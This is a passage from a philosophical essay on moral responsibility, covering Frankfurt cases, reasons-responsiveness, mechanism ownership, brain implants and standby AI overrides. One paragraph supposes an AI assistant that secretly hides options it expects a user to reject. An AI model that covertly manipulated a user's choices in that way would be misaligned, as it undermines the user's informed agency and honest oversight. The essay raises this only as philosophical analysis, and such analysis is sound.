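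Fischer places his view between PAP and the view of R. Jay Wallace, who requires only that the agent have a general capacity to respond to reasons when she acts. Fischer also requires that the action actually result from a mechanism with a power linked to the incentive the agent faced. Brown may object that the mechanism's power does not help him if he could not use it. Fischer can dismiss this objection only if Frankfurt cases have already shown that responsibility does not require the power to do otherwise, so his test cannot be independent evidence for that conclusion.

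### The man who would leave only for a fire

Alfred Mele's objection concerns weak reactivity. His character Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house in ten years, but he would leave if it were on fire. Suppose that Fred recognises the usual reasons for going out. His deliberation is then regularly receptive, and it is weakly reactive because he would act on a reason to leave in one situation, the fire. Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore implies that he is responsible for staying at home on an ordinary day. Mele thinks he is not.

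Fischer answers that being responsible is not the same as being blameworthy, and that a good theory may have jarring results in difficult cases. He is also willing to raise the standard by arranging Fred's reasons in "spheres of responsiveness", with extreme reasons such as a fire in the outer spheres. Reacting to a reason in an outer sphere might then not be enough for responsibility. Fischer doesn't say which spheres are too far out to be enough, and doesn't think he has to. But the disagreement about Fred is largely about that, so the proposal allows Mele's verdict without explaining it.

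Fischer and Ravizza defended this low standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. On this view, the fire shows that Fred's deliberation has the power to get him out of the house. When he stays in despite a lesser reason to leave, he has that power but does not use it.

Many commentators, including Pereboom, McKenna and Gary Watson, have rejected this claim. A fire may frighten Fred enough to overcome his fear of going out, whereas an invitation to dinner does not. If such terror amounts to a different mechanism, the fire does not show that Fred can react to anything, and he fails the test.

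*Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) challenges the claim on different grounds. It uses the psychology of psychopaths to argue that at least two systems underlie the recognition of reasons, and that reactivity divides in a similar way. If so, someone may be able to react to one sort of reason but not to another.

According to Todd and Tognazzini, Fischer has since argued that the basic theory can survive without the claim. He also thinks the claim fits with his spheres, since someone who can react to any reason may still find it very hard to do so in a particular context. But without the claim, a single reaction in some remote situation is little evidence of whether the agent could have reacted to the reason she actually faced.

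McKenna would therefore require the agent to react in more than one situation, though not in as broad a pattern as receptivity requires. Mele pointed out to him that it is hard to say how many. McKenna suggests that the standard could be just high enough to deal with the counterexamples, but this would use the verdicts to set the standard that ought to explain them. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) argues for a much higher level of control, which it calls regular reasons-responsiveness. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) takes up Mele's objection and distinguishes weakly from strongly sufficient reasons for acting.

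Another approach keeps the low threshold and lets responsibility above it vary in degree. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, compare two people who break a promise to collect a friend from the airport. Marcia is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch. Thomas is watching a favourite film and doesn't feel like going. Either would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both are weakly reactive and responsible, but Thomas seems more to blame.

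Coates and Swenson explain the difference by asking how much the world would have to change before each of them acted on a sufficient reason to leave. A slightly more urgent request would presumably have been enough for Thomas, while Marcia might have needed something much more dramatic. The smaller the change needed, the more responsible the person is. They treat receptivity in a similar way, which helps explain why young adolescents seem less responsible than adults. Fischer and Ravizza, by contrast, treat responsibility as all or nothing and allow degrees only of blameworthiness.

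Treating responsibility as a matter of degree seems to describe Fred better than a simple yes or no. If a fire is the only thing that would get him out of the house, he is barely responsible for staying in. Mele could still object that Fred should not count as responsible at all.

### Tony's blind spot

Todd and Tognazzini found a similar gap concerning receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps someone, here called Ben, to amuse a friend. Tony understands that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he would refrain from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. But, inexplicably, he cannot see Ben's pain as a reason not to slap him. He would not recognise that reason in any possible situation in which his actual kind of mechanism operates.

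Tony's mechanism appears to be moderately responsive, although it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised. He recognises a wide range of reasons, including moral ones, and would act on at least one of them. Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfection, so failing to recognise one reason should not disqualify him.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a pattern with such an odd blind spot is not understandable. Tony's mechanism would then fail the test, and he would not be responsible for slapping Ben. But if he acted on the same mechanism when he slapped Jessica, he would not be responsible for that either, even though he knows that her pain matters. Whichever way they classify the pattern, they misjudge his responsibility for one of the two slaps.

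Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. One is to say that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece, so anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise them all. This is even harder to believe than the original claim, because people seem able to recognise some reasons but not others.

A more modest proposal applies the idea only to reasons of the same type. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would suspect him of being obstinate or lying. Perhaps Tony's condition is impossible in the same way. But Clarke pointed out that the counterexample also works with a whole type of reason. If Tony were blind to everyone's pain but sensitive to every other kind of reason, he would still pass the test, yet he couldn't recognise the only reason he had not to slap Ben.

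Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add the requirement that there be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the *actual* reason to do otherwise is present, and the agent recognises it. With this requirement, Tony lacks guidance control when he slaps Ben but can have it when he slaps Jessica. They credit Fischer with being the first to notice a version of the problem.

The repair fits well with Fischer's answer to Brown, which also linked the mechanism to the reason the agent actually faced. For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza could get that link from their claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Anyone who gives up that claim seems to need to require that the mechanism be able to react to the actual reason as well as recognise it, and Fred might not meet that requirement.

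### Which mechanism is the same one?

The test depends on holding the *same kind* of mechanism fixed, and Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for what counts as the same kind. If we describe Jones's mechanism as "deliberation that ends in a vote for Reagan", it could never lead to any other vote, and describing mechanisms this way would make everybody unresponsive. If we describe it as "whatever goes on in Jones's brain", it includes the stimulation the computer would have used. "Ordinary deliberation" is a natural choice between these, but the theory needs a justification for choosing it.

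The choice of description can also matter in ordinary cases. Coates and Swenson hold fixed Marcia's *depressed* practical reasoning. If they held fixed her practical reasoning in general, the way she reasons when she is well would count too, and she might look as reactive as Thomas. Leaving out her depression makes her seem too responsible, but including every detail of her mood that afternoon might leave no possible situation in which she gets up.

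Fischer admits that individuating mechanisms raises puzzles but does not think they are fatal. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* offers a common-sense account of the kinds of mechanism that matter. McKenna has sketched another account, based on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions as showing good or ill will. His account would make the kinds less arbitrary, but they would then depend partly on the practice of judging people that the theory is meant to explain.

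Carl Ginet proposes to drop mechanisms and ask about "the agent as he actually was". Given the dispositions Jones had before any intervention, he would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons. The dispositions he would have had if the computer had taken over are irrelevant.

Fischer likes the idea but suspects that it faces the same problem, because we must still say what belongs to the agent as he actually was. He seems to be right, since Jones as he actually was had a device in his brain, and Ginet needs a reason to exclude it as much as Fischer does.

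### Responsive agents

Brink and Nelkin also assess agents instead of mechanisms, but mainly for a different reason. They think that when we excuse people, we are interested in what *they* can do, not in what some process inside them can do. A responsible agent must have what they call normative competence, which is the cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and the volitional capacity to act accordingly. They treat these capacities as equally important, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require much more of receptivity than of reactivity.

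This suits cases like Fred's. If the volitional capacity matters as much as the cognitive one, it is not enough that he would leave the house in a fire. Brink and Nelkin do not say exactly how responsive someone must be, but they consider both strong and weak responsiveness implausible standards.

They also require situational control. A competent person may have an excuse if something outside her, such as a threat, takes away her fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. This makes Jones a harder case for them than for Fischer. Jones is competent, but Black's computer seems to leave him no opportunity to vote for Carter. Fischer avoids this difficulty because he looks only at the deliberation that produced the vote. However, *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) notes that Nelkin is one of several responsiveness theorists who do not accept the usual reasoning about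 Frankfurt cases.

McKenna shows that an agent-based theory can be consistent with Frankfurt's view. In his later work he attributed responsiveness to agents rather than mechanisms, but he still held that freedom depends on the actual sequence. Like Fischer and Ravizza, he counts an agent's dispositions as part of that sequence, so Jones can be a responsive agent even while Black is ready to intervene.

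More recently, Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's later version of the theory cannot explain why it matters morally whether someone knows they are doing wrong. Someone who is competent to tell right from wrong in general might still not know that a particular act is wrong. The objection is weaker against Fischer and Ravizza, because they treat knowledge as a condition of responsibility separate from control.

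### Sartorio's appeal to actual causes

All these theories define responsiveness by what would happen in other situations. Sartorio argues that this fits badly with Frankfurt's idea that only the actual history of an action matters. In her example, Frank shoots his enemy Furt in revenge, but he would have held back if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots an enemy for the same sort of reason and would have done it regardless of any children. By the usual test, only Frank acts freely. But if the same kinds of desires and beliefs caused both shootings, the two men seem to differ only in what they would have done in other situations.

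Sartorio solves this by finding a difference in the actual causes. She holds that absences can be causes, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it. One cause of Frank's choice is that Furt did not have five dependent children. The corresponding absence is not a cause of Insensitive Frank's choice, because the children would have made no difference to him. Franklin (2016), in a review of *Causation and Free Will*, gives the resulting definition: an agent is sensitive to reasons when the causes of her action include the absence of sufficient reasons to refrain, for an appropriately wide range of such reasons.

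The definition applies even if a neuroscientist is ready to make Frank shoot. Frank would then have shot Furt whether or not the children were there, but Sartorio denies that an effect must depend on its cause in this way. The absence of the children can be a cause even though the neuroscientist would have produced the same result if they had been there.

Franklin doubts that her argument supports this conclusion. She argues that the absence is a cause by pointing out that Frank would have refrained if the children had existed. But she has argued elsewhere that this kind of dependence is not always enough for causation, and she does not say when it is. The neuroscientist's presence creates a further problem because it removes the dependence.

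Franklin also sees a conflict with another part of Sartorio's theory. Sartorio thinks that switching a train between two tracks does not cause it to reach the station if both tracks lead there. By the same reasoning, Frank's motives might seem to determine only how he comes to choose to shoot, because the neuroscientist would have produced the choice anyway. Sartorio replies that the absence of those motives would not itself have caused the choice, although it would have led the neuroscientist to cause it. Franklin objects that someone who lights the fuse of a bomb causes the explosion, and he thinks the missing motives would trigger the neuroscientist in much the same way.

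Clarke (2018), in *Free will, causation, and absence*, challenges Sartorio's attempt to define sensitivity without reference to what would have happened. Another problem is that absences are everywhere. If the lack of a good film helps cause someone to stay home for the weekend, so does the lack of brutal intruders who would have driven her out. It is hard to find a principled way to count the first absence as a cause but not the second.

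Sartorio's position is closer to Fischer's than it first appears. Sartorio (2018) allows that facts about causes may rest on facts about what would have happened. Her view differs in that the causal facts ground freedom more directly. Fischer and Ravizza can similarly say that a mechanism's responsiveness is an actual fact about it, even if we describe that fact using imagined situations. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* warns that the argument about what counts as "actual" could become merely verbal.

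The 2022 article restates her challenge as a question about explanation. If a glass falls and does not break, its fragility does not seem to explain what happened. Frank's responsiveness is also a disposition he did not show that day, so it may seem not to explain why he fired. If facts that do not explain an action are irrelevant to responsibility for it, as Frankfurt's reasoning about Black suggests, responsiveness might be irrelevant too.

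The article's answer relies on David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Frank shot Furt partly because he believed that Furt should die, and he would have revised this belief if he had learned about the children. Insensitive Frank held his belief so stubbornly that no such news would have changed it. On a view that defines beliefs partly by how they respond to evidence, these are different states of mind, much as a normal belief about a friend differs from the delusion that an impostor has replaced him. Saying that Frank was responsive therefore describes the beliefs that actually led him to shoot.

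A critic who thinks the two beliefs differ only in what they would have led to will not accept this answer. But it gives Fischer a reason to treat Jones's responsiveness and Black's computer differently, although both concern things that never happened. We can learn what kind of beliefs and desires produced Jones's vote from his responsiveness, but not from the computer's readiness to intervene.

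## When is that process the agent's own, and can it include an implant?

We can learn from Jones's responsiveness what kind of beliefs and desires produced his vote, but not how he came to have them. If a surgeon had secretly implanted them the night before, his deliberation might still have responded to reasons as well as anyone's. Because secret brain stimulation or hypnosis could also produce responsiveness, Fischer holds that it is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. The ownership condition is meant to exclude such cases.

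Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, imagine that Mary has always strongly supported the right to abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants new preferences, and she finds herself opposed to it. The new preferences respond to reasons, since Mary would support abortion if she came to see good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still think that she is not responsible for acting on them, at least at first. In their view, her choices are not her own, in a sense that they admit is hard to specify.

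### Taking responsibility

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, an agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. This does not mean owning up to a particular action. She takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, and from then on this covers the actions that come from it. She must meet three conditions:

1. She sees herself as a source of effects, so that what happens in the world depends in part on her choices and movements.
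2. She accepts that she is a fair target of other people's reactions, such as resentment and gratitude, to what she does.
3. She bases both of these views on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Fischer says that people typically come to meet the first two conditions gradually, through moral education. When a child snatches a toy, her brother cries and her parents are cross with her. In time she comes to expect both reactions and to think it fair that her parents are cross. The third condition deals with a more thorough surgeon, who implants in a patient both new preferences and the belief that she is responsible for acting on them. The patient's view of herself would then come from the operation and not from her evidence.

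Mele objects with the example of Phil, who has thought hard about determinism and concluded that moral responsibility is only a useful myth. Phil still cares about other people's welfare and acts accordingly, so he seems as responsible as anyone else.

Fischer and Ravizza accept that Phil is not responsible. They compare him to an addict who takes a drug because he knows it is futile to resist, and to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. Both are passive about what happens next. They lack "self-engagement", and so does Phil, because he does not see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. But the addict and the sailor are right that they can't change the outcome, whereas Phil's ability to steer his behaviour is intact. If semicompatibilism is true, he has escaped responsibility by making a philosophical mistake. Fischer and Ravizza concede that making responsibility depend on how people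 see themselves is one of the most contentious parts of their theory and perhaps the hardest to argue for.

### Does it matter where the process came from?

Russell (2010), in *Selective Hard Compatibilism*, argues against the idea that the history of a mechanism matters. Imagine two people, Anna and Bea, who have the same capacities and deliberate, decide and act in the same way. Natural causes produced Anna's way of deliberating, while another person intentionally produced Bea's. As Russell reads Fischer and Ravizza, only Anna owns her mechanism, so only she is responsible. But Bea can do everything Anna can, and nobody who deals with them could tell them apart.

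Neither woman chose her mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza cannot require such a choice, because a person could choose a mechanism only by using one she already had. If she chose that one too, she must have used an earlier one to do so, and the first one she used must be one she did not choose. Russell concludes that compatibilists must either explain why history matters or accept that a secretly manipulated person can be responsible.

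He also describes a standard that libertarians can meet. Suppose someone could implant in Bea a capacity for libertarian free will, which would let her decide differently in exactly the same circumstances. It would not matter who had implanted it, because the implanter could not control how she used it. If the implanted mechanism merely responds to reasons, the implanter might have designed it to produce a particular choice in a particular situation. Russell's libertarian suspects that this kind of control is what troubles us about manipulation, and that we obscure it when we talk about history.

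Fischer and Ravizza had already answered a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who granted that a surgeon like Mary's acts wrongly but thought the surgeon might still have created a responsible agent. They reply that history plainly matters in some cases. A man who chose to get drunk is responsible for what he then does, but an equally drunk man whose drink someone spiked is not. They grant that this does not settle the matter, but they think it would be odd if history mattered only when responsiveness was missing.

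It may not be so odd for a defender of Bratman to accept the verdict about the two drinkers but not the one about Mary. The drinker's history matters because it contains an earlier moment of control, which makes up for the control he lacks now. Mary is responsive now, so there is nothing for her history to make up for.

A better reply is that Fischer and Ravizza do not make responsibility depend on whether a process has a natural or artificial origin. Mary could become responsible soon after the operation if she found out about it and accepted her new preferences, even though their origin would not change. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom discusses Fischer's view that a man called Plum can be responsible even if someone deliberately determined what he would do by designing him at the start of his life, but not if someone manipulates him directly and immediately.

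So Bea's mechanism could be her own despite its origin, provided she has taken responsibility for mechanisms of that kind. This answers Russell's complaint as he states it, but he could give Bea all the beliefs Anna has about herself and stipulate that the surgeon implanted those too. Bea would then meet the first two conditions and fail the third only because of her history, and Russell could ask again why her history should matter.

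Mary took responsibility for her own practical reasoning as a child, and she is still reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza say that taking responsibility then doesn't cover her new opinions, because reasoning with implanted inputs is a different kind of mechanism. They find this "tolerably clear", but they have no general rule for telling kinds of mechanism apart, so they have to rely on what seems natural.

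In their other example, Judith has always hated violence. Scientists implant in her a very strong but not irresistible desire to hit a friend she is meeting for coffee, and she gives in to it. She would have resisted if that had been the only way to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. Bratman thinks she is culpable, which Fischer and Ravizza call too severe. Yet they hold Fred, the man who would leave his house only for a fire, responsible for staying in, because we can assume his phobia developed in a way that makes it his own.

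Judith's case is weaker evidence for the ownership condition than Mary's. Someone who would resist an urge only to save the planet has very little control over it, wherever it came from, so we may be excusing Judith because she lacks control. Mary's new preferences could be as responsive to reasons as her old ones were, so anyone who excuses her must do so because of how she acquired them.

### The anti-akrasia chip

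Mary did not know about her surgery or consent to it. The philosopher Ovenden considers a chip that someone has willingly made part of her life to counter akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. Ovenden argues that a person can own a responsive process and still not guide what she does.

In one possible version of the case, Ruth often concludes that she ought to go for a run and then stays on the sofa. She has a chip implanted that detects what she judges best and triggers that action whenever her resolve is about to fail. On Tuesday evening she decides that she should run. Her resolve starts to fail, the chip operates, and she goes out.

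Ruth runs intentionally, and the process behind her run is responsive to reasons. If she had hurt her ankle, she would have judged it best to rest, and the chip would not have sent her out. She probably reacts to reasons more reliably than people without a chip. She has also taken responsibility for the process, because she knows that her judgements now take effect through the chip, accepts praise and blame for the results, and has months of experience to support both.

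Yet the chip seems to be what gets Ruth out of the door. Ovenden assumes that having guidance control over an action means actually guiding it. If that is right and Ruth does not guide her run, owning a responsive mechanism is not enough for guidance control.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the chip makes this a different kind of mechanism from ordinary reasoning. But that means only that Ruth had to take responsibility for the new kind, and she has. To deny that the mechanism is Ruth's, they would also have to claim that some mechanisms can never become a person's own, which is hard to reconcile with their view that Mary could come to own hers.

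They could also argue that Ruth does guide her run. People use alarm clocks and medicines to help them do what they think best, and we still treat the resulting actions as their own. This argument is more convincing if the chip strengthens Ruth's desire to run than if it drives her legs. If it drives her legs, she is more like Sally when a sneeze turns the steering wheel, except that the movement matches what Ruth had decided.

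Philosophers have long known that such a match is not enough for action. In a standard example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire causes what he wanted, but he does not drop the man intentionally. Because of cases like this, known as deviant causal chains, Di Nucci (2013) gives up defining action by its causes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. He starts from control instead, drawing on Frankfurt's idea of guidance. For Frankfurt, a driver who is coasting downhill and happy with the car's course is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to correct its course.

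By that standard, Ruth guides her run if she could stop or change direction after the chip started it. But Fischer can't simply add this condition, because the ability to stop looks like a power to do otherwise, which guidance control is not supposed to require. He would have to describe that ability as a disposition of the process, as he does with Jones's ability to respond to news about Reagan.

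Finally, he could reject Ovenden's assumption and treat "guidance control" as a technical name for whatever control responsibility requires. Ruth may well deserve some credit for her run because she chose to have the chip. But Sally actually guides her car, which is why the driving examples persuade people that guidance control matters. The examples would be much less persuasive if the term no longer implied that the agent guides what happens.

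### Control over the goal and control over the process

Implants that restore speech raise a practical version of Ruth's problem. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) discusses devices under development for people who cannot speak. The user vividly imagines saying something, and electrodes on the surface of the brain record activity in areas that plan the movements of the mouth and throat. Software infers the intended sounds, and a synthesiser produces them. The software also fills gaps and corrects errors using a statistical model of which words tend to follow which, so part of what the listener hears may come from the model.

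Maslen and Rainey distinguish control over the goal of an action from control over the process of carrying it out. The user of one brain-controlled wheelchair can command it to go forward, stop, turn left or turn right, and the chair avoids obstacles by itself. She wants to cross the room and may not care which path the chair takes. Leaving the details to the chair can help her do what she wants.

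Speech is different because people often start a sentence with only a vague intention, such as disagreeing with someone, and find the words as they go. This leaves no finished sentence to set as a device's goal, and speakers usually care how they put things. A speech implant therefore has to give its user continuous influence over the words. Maslen and Rainey, following other writers on neurotechnology, call this "guidance control". They mean the ability to adjust an action while it is under way, not Fischer and Ravizza's condition for responsibility.

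They compare the implant to predictive text on a phone. Someone writing a message can delete a suggested word, and nothing goes out until she presses "send". Live speech has no draft, so the user would benefit from a way to stop the device mid-sentence. She also needs control over whether it speaks at all, or it might voice her private thoughts.

This distinction helps with Ruth, who chose the goal and left the process to her chip. If all she wanted was the exercise, she may have lost no more than the wheelchair user has. But if she wanted to get herself out of the house by willpower, the chip has taken over the part she cared about.

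Maslen and Rainey also separate responsibility for an output from ownership of its content. A user owns the content, in their sense, if she endorses the words as expressing her views or feelings, which is different from owning a mechanism. Suppose Leo knows that his implant sometimes inserts insults, and he uses it to give a speech at a funeral. If it insults the widow, he may be responsible, because he could foresee the risk. But the insult does not express his opinion of her, so she can fairly resent him for carelessness but would be mistaken to resent him for contempt.

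Accuracy does not guarantee this kind of ownership either. The device might reproduce, word for word, an intrusive thought that Leo rejects. It might also select a word that he had not planned but is happy to stand by.

Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, finds a related gap in devices that control movement. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, played chess on a livestream in March 2024 by imagining how the cursor should move. A user can imagine several movements while considering what to do, and the device might carry out one they were only contemplating. Mehta argues that some such movements would be voluntary but unintentional. A player could take responsibility for using the implant, knowing this might happen, without having decided on the move it made.

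### What a user would have to know about an AI component

An AI component could be part of the process behind someone's choices without being inside her head. The 2025 review *Human-controllable AI* takes the ownership condition to require that agents understand and accept their decision mechanisms. But Fischer and Ravizza say that an agent need not know everything about where a mechanism's inputs come from or how it works inside. Nobody knows all of that about her own brain either. Mary would have to learn that the operation had taken place and what it had changed, but she would not need to understand neurosurgery.

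Suppose a standby AI overrides only choices outside a permitted range. As long as it does nothing, the user acts on her ordinary reasoning, for which she took responsibility long ago. She can own what she does without knowing about the AI, just as Jones can without knowing about Black. Her knowledge of the AI starts to matter when it overrides a choice or influences the choices it lets pass.

She would then see herself correctly as a source of effects only if she knew that the AI was there, roughly what it would override, and whether it also influenced her within the permitted range. She could accept that she is a fair target for the results only if she had some idea of how often it makes mistakes and how serious they are. Maslen and Rainey similarly argue that an implant user without full control can still be responsible if she knows the limits of her control and the likely outcomes.

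The requirement that she base these views on evidence is harder to meet. If the AI can change her choice without leaving a trace, she may believe that she made every decision alone, and her experience will seem to confirm it. She would need a reliable way to find out when the AI had acted, such as a signal at the time or a record she could check afterwards.

An AI can also influence someone without overriding anything. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) examines how far a user will still identify with her decisions when an assistant draws up plans of action from data about her past behaviour. If she knows that a plan is a suggestion, it resembles advice from a friend, and weighing advice is part of ordinary deliberation. If the assistant secretly hid the options it expected her to reject, her reasoning would be more like Mary's. Many real assistants will fall between these two cases, where Fischer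 and Ravizza's reliance on what seems natural is little help.

Software also changes after people have agreed to use it. If the developer retrains the AI or narrows its permitted range, the user may be acting on a kind of process she has never taken responsibility for. She would need to know if the AI had started to override choices it used to allow, but she would not need to hear about every small repair.

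## Does an override that is never used change what a person can do?

A user can own her ordinary reasoning without knowing about a standby AI only if the idle AI is not part of that reasoning. Frankfurt and Fischer likewise assume that Black's idle computer is not part of Jones's reasoning. They leave it out when judging Jones because it did nothing to produce his vote for Reagan. Some defenders of PAP also leave it out, but they conclude that Jones could have voted for Carter. Neil Levy doubts that anyone is entitled to leave it out, because he thinks an idle device can change what a person is capable of.

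### The glass and its guard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a general ability, which a person keeps even when her present circumstances prevent its use, from the ability to do something in her actual situation, which philosophers often call a specific ability. In its example, Tim is lost in the wilderness, miles from the nearest car. He still has the general ability to drive, since he hasn't forgotten how, but he lacks the specific ability.

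Jones seems to have the general ability to vote for Carter, because Black's computer only monitors him and leaves his powers of deliberation unchanged. Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara use this to defend PAP. On their approach, the only alternative a person needs in order to be responsible for an action is a *general* ability to act differently. Jones meets that condition, so his case does not refute the principle.

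These philosophers are known as dispositional compatibilists because they take abilities to be dispositions, or something very like them. A fragile glass would not break if someone swung a hammer at it while a guard stood ready to wrap it in padding before anything hit it. The glass would still be fragile, because fragility depends on what the glass itself is like. Philosophers once defined a fragile thing as one that would break if struck, but cases like this persuaded many of them to give up that simple definition. On this view, Jones is like the glass, because Black would interfere with his brain before he could choose Carter but has not yet done so.

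The reworded principle still explains many ordinary excuses, provided that severe compulsions remove or reduce the relevant general ability. It also makes determinism look less threatening, since a person sitting in silence still has the general ability to speak, even if earlier events settled that she would be silent. But *Why Frankfurt-style cases don't help (much)* accepts that responsibility does not require alternatives and argues that it requires certain powers, which are arguably incompatible with determinism.

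Fischer makes a similar point when he compares Jones to a sugar lump, so he and the dispositional compatibilists agree about much of what Jones is like. They disagree about whether this makes Jones able to do otherwise in the sense PAP has traditionally required.

### Skill without opportunity

Clarke, Ann Whittle and Fischer all question whether it does. A skill that someone has no chance to use is not what people usually mean by an alternative. In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Cohen imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps walking in a dry part of the Grand Canyon when an armed fan threatens to kill a bystander unless Phelps immediately swims 200 metres of butterfly. Phelps has the skill, but nobody could hold him responsible for not swimming. Whittle had already argued, against Vihvelin and Fara, that responsibility seems to require the opportunity to do otherwise as well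 as the ability.

In later work Vihvelin distinguishes *narrow* ability (having what it takes to do something) from *wide* ability, which also requires the means and opportunity, with nothing external in the way. She holds that a standby party who would act on an involuntary sign does not take away Jones's ability to choose otherwise. Cohen argues that she must mean the wide ability, because Phelps has the narrow ability and it makes no difference to his responsibility.

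To show that Jones lacks the wide ability, Cohen describes Julie, who is standing at the edge of a cliff. An injured camper needs her help on another cliff, too far away to jump to. Black, who is hundreds of miles away, would make a bridge appear if a device in Julie's brain detected the sign that she was about to step out. Julie knows this, but helping would make her late for a once-in-a-lifetime concert, so she walks away. It seems that she could have helped, but only because Black would have made the bridge appear.

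In the reverse example, the bridge is already there, and Black would remove it on detecting the same sign. If we count Black's plan when it gives Julie an ability, we should also count it when it takes one away. Cohen concludes that we should count it for Jones too. Unlike Julie, Jones does not know about Black, but his ignorance does not change what would happen if the sign appeared, because Black's plan depends only on the sign.

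Cohen's conclusion is only about ability, and Frankfurt can welcome it, since he never thought that Jones could have done otherwise. Haji and Hebert (2018), in *Ability, Frankfurt Examples, and Obligation*, also deny that people in these cases have the specific ability to refrain, but they hold that an act can be morally required or forbidden only if the person is able both to do it and not to do it. On this view, it was neither obligatory nor impermissible for Jones to vote as he did. That is less welcome to Frankfurt, because anyone who thinks that people deserve blame only for doing something impermissible would find it hard to blame Jones, even if he had guidance control.

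The reworded PAP faces another difficulty when the backup is inside the agent. Daniel Cohen (a different Cohen) and Toby Handfield pointed out that such cases are possible, and Kaiserman gives an example in which Ann decides to steal Cecilia's bag for reasons of her own. If she had decided against it, her latent kleptomania would have made her steal it anyway. If kleptomania removes the general ability to refrain when it causes a theft, it is hard to see how Ann could have that ability here, since she has the same disorder. Yet she seems responsible, because the disorder didn't cause this theft.

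Kaiserman thinks that Frankfurt, by leaving Black's means open, supplied a recipe for such cases: take whatever a defender of PAP thinks would make a person unable to do otherwise, and turn it into an unused backup. The defender could block this move by choosing a sense of "could" that ignores whatever did not cause the action, but then the explanation would rest entirely on the facts about causes. Kaiserman compares this to defending the claim that all bachelors can walk on Mars by inventing a sense of "can" that applies to every unmarried man.

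### The surgeon who would have helped

Frankfurt's own argument also depends on ignoring what did not cause the action, and Levy asks what justifies this. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy contrasts Black, a disabler, with what he calls a Frankfurt enabler, a standby party ready to help someone do what she could not do alone.

In Levy's main example, Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a pathological fear of deep water, and if she tried to reach the child she would panic and fail. She doesn't know how strong the phobia is and wrongly believes she could rescue the child by herself. A kindly neurosurgeon has secretly implanted a chip that would dampen her fear if she decided to try. She decides not to try, the surgeon does nothing, and the child drowns.

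The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Without the surgeon, Jillian could not have saved the child, so she would not have been responsible for the death, although she would have deserved blame for not trying.
2. With the surgeon standing by, she could have saved the child, and she is responsible for the death.
3. The surgeon did nothing, so his mere readiness gave her a capacity on which her responsibility depends.
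4. If an idle enabler can add such a capacity, there is no principled reason to assume that an idle disabler cannot take one away.
5. So we are not entitled to assume that Jones, with Black's device in his head, still has the capacities that responsibility requires.

Levy challenges Frankfurt's reason for saying that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, but he does not show that Jones has lost anything.

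Levy also thinks the idle device seems irrelevant because we tacitly assume that a person's mind stops at the skull, and so treat the device as part of her surroundings. According to the extended mind hypothesis, which Levy (2011) discusses in *Neuroethics and the extended mind*, this assumption is false. The hypothesis relies on the parity principle that something outside the head counts as part of the mind if it does the job that a process in the brain would otherwise do. If someone looks up addresses in a notebook as readily as other people remember them, the notebook might then be part of her memory. Critics object that marks in a notebook have no meaning of their own, or that external aids are too varied to form a single category in a science of the mind.

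If minds can extend in this way, the surgeon's chip might belong to the system that would have carried Jillian through the water, and Black's computer might belong to the system that produced Jones's vote. But Ann's kleptomania makes Levy's diagnosis doubtful. Her kleptomania and the dormant addiction in Frankfurt's later example are both inside the head, yet we ignore them as readily as we ignore Black. We seem to ignore a backup because it did nothing, wherever it is. Levy could give up his diagnosis and keep the five steps, which do not depend on it.

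### Did Jillian gain anything?

Ishtiyaque Haji and McKenna reject the third step. They think an agent gains or loses a capacity only when someone actually intervenes. Until the surgeon dampens Jillian's fear, she is as phobic as before.

Levy replies that a disposition can depend on things that are currently inactive. For example, a sprinkler system makes a building better able to survive a fire even when no water is flowing. That seems right, but the sprinklers are part of the building, and the two sides disagree about whether the chip is part of Jillian in the same way.

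Cova, in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, explains the difference between Jillian's two situations without attributing a new capacity to her. In both, she omits to *try* to save the child. She also omits to *save* the child only when the surgeon is ready, because only then would trying have worked. What someone omits depends on what was possible for her, whereas someone who votes for Reagan does so whatever else she could have done. Clarke also objects that Levy's conclusion about omissions does not apply to actions.

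Even if Jillian did gain an ability, Cova doubts that it was the kind Levy needs. Some abilities, such as responding to reasons, are needed to be responsible for anything at all. Others matter only to particular acts or omissions. If Jillian had walked on and mugged someone, her fear of deep water would have been no excuse, so she already had the first kind of ability without the surgeon. Levy would have to show that a device that is never used can add or remove abilities of that first kind.

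### Judging Jones directly

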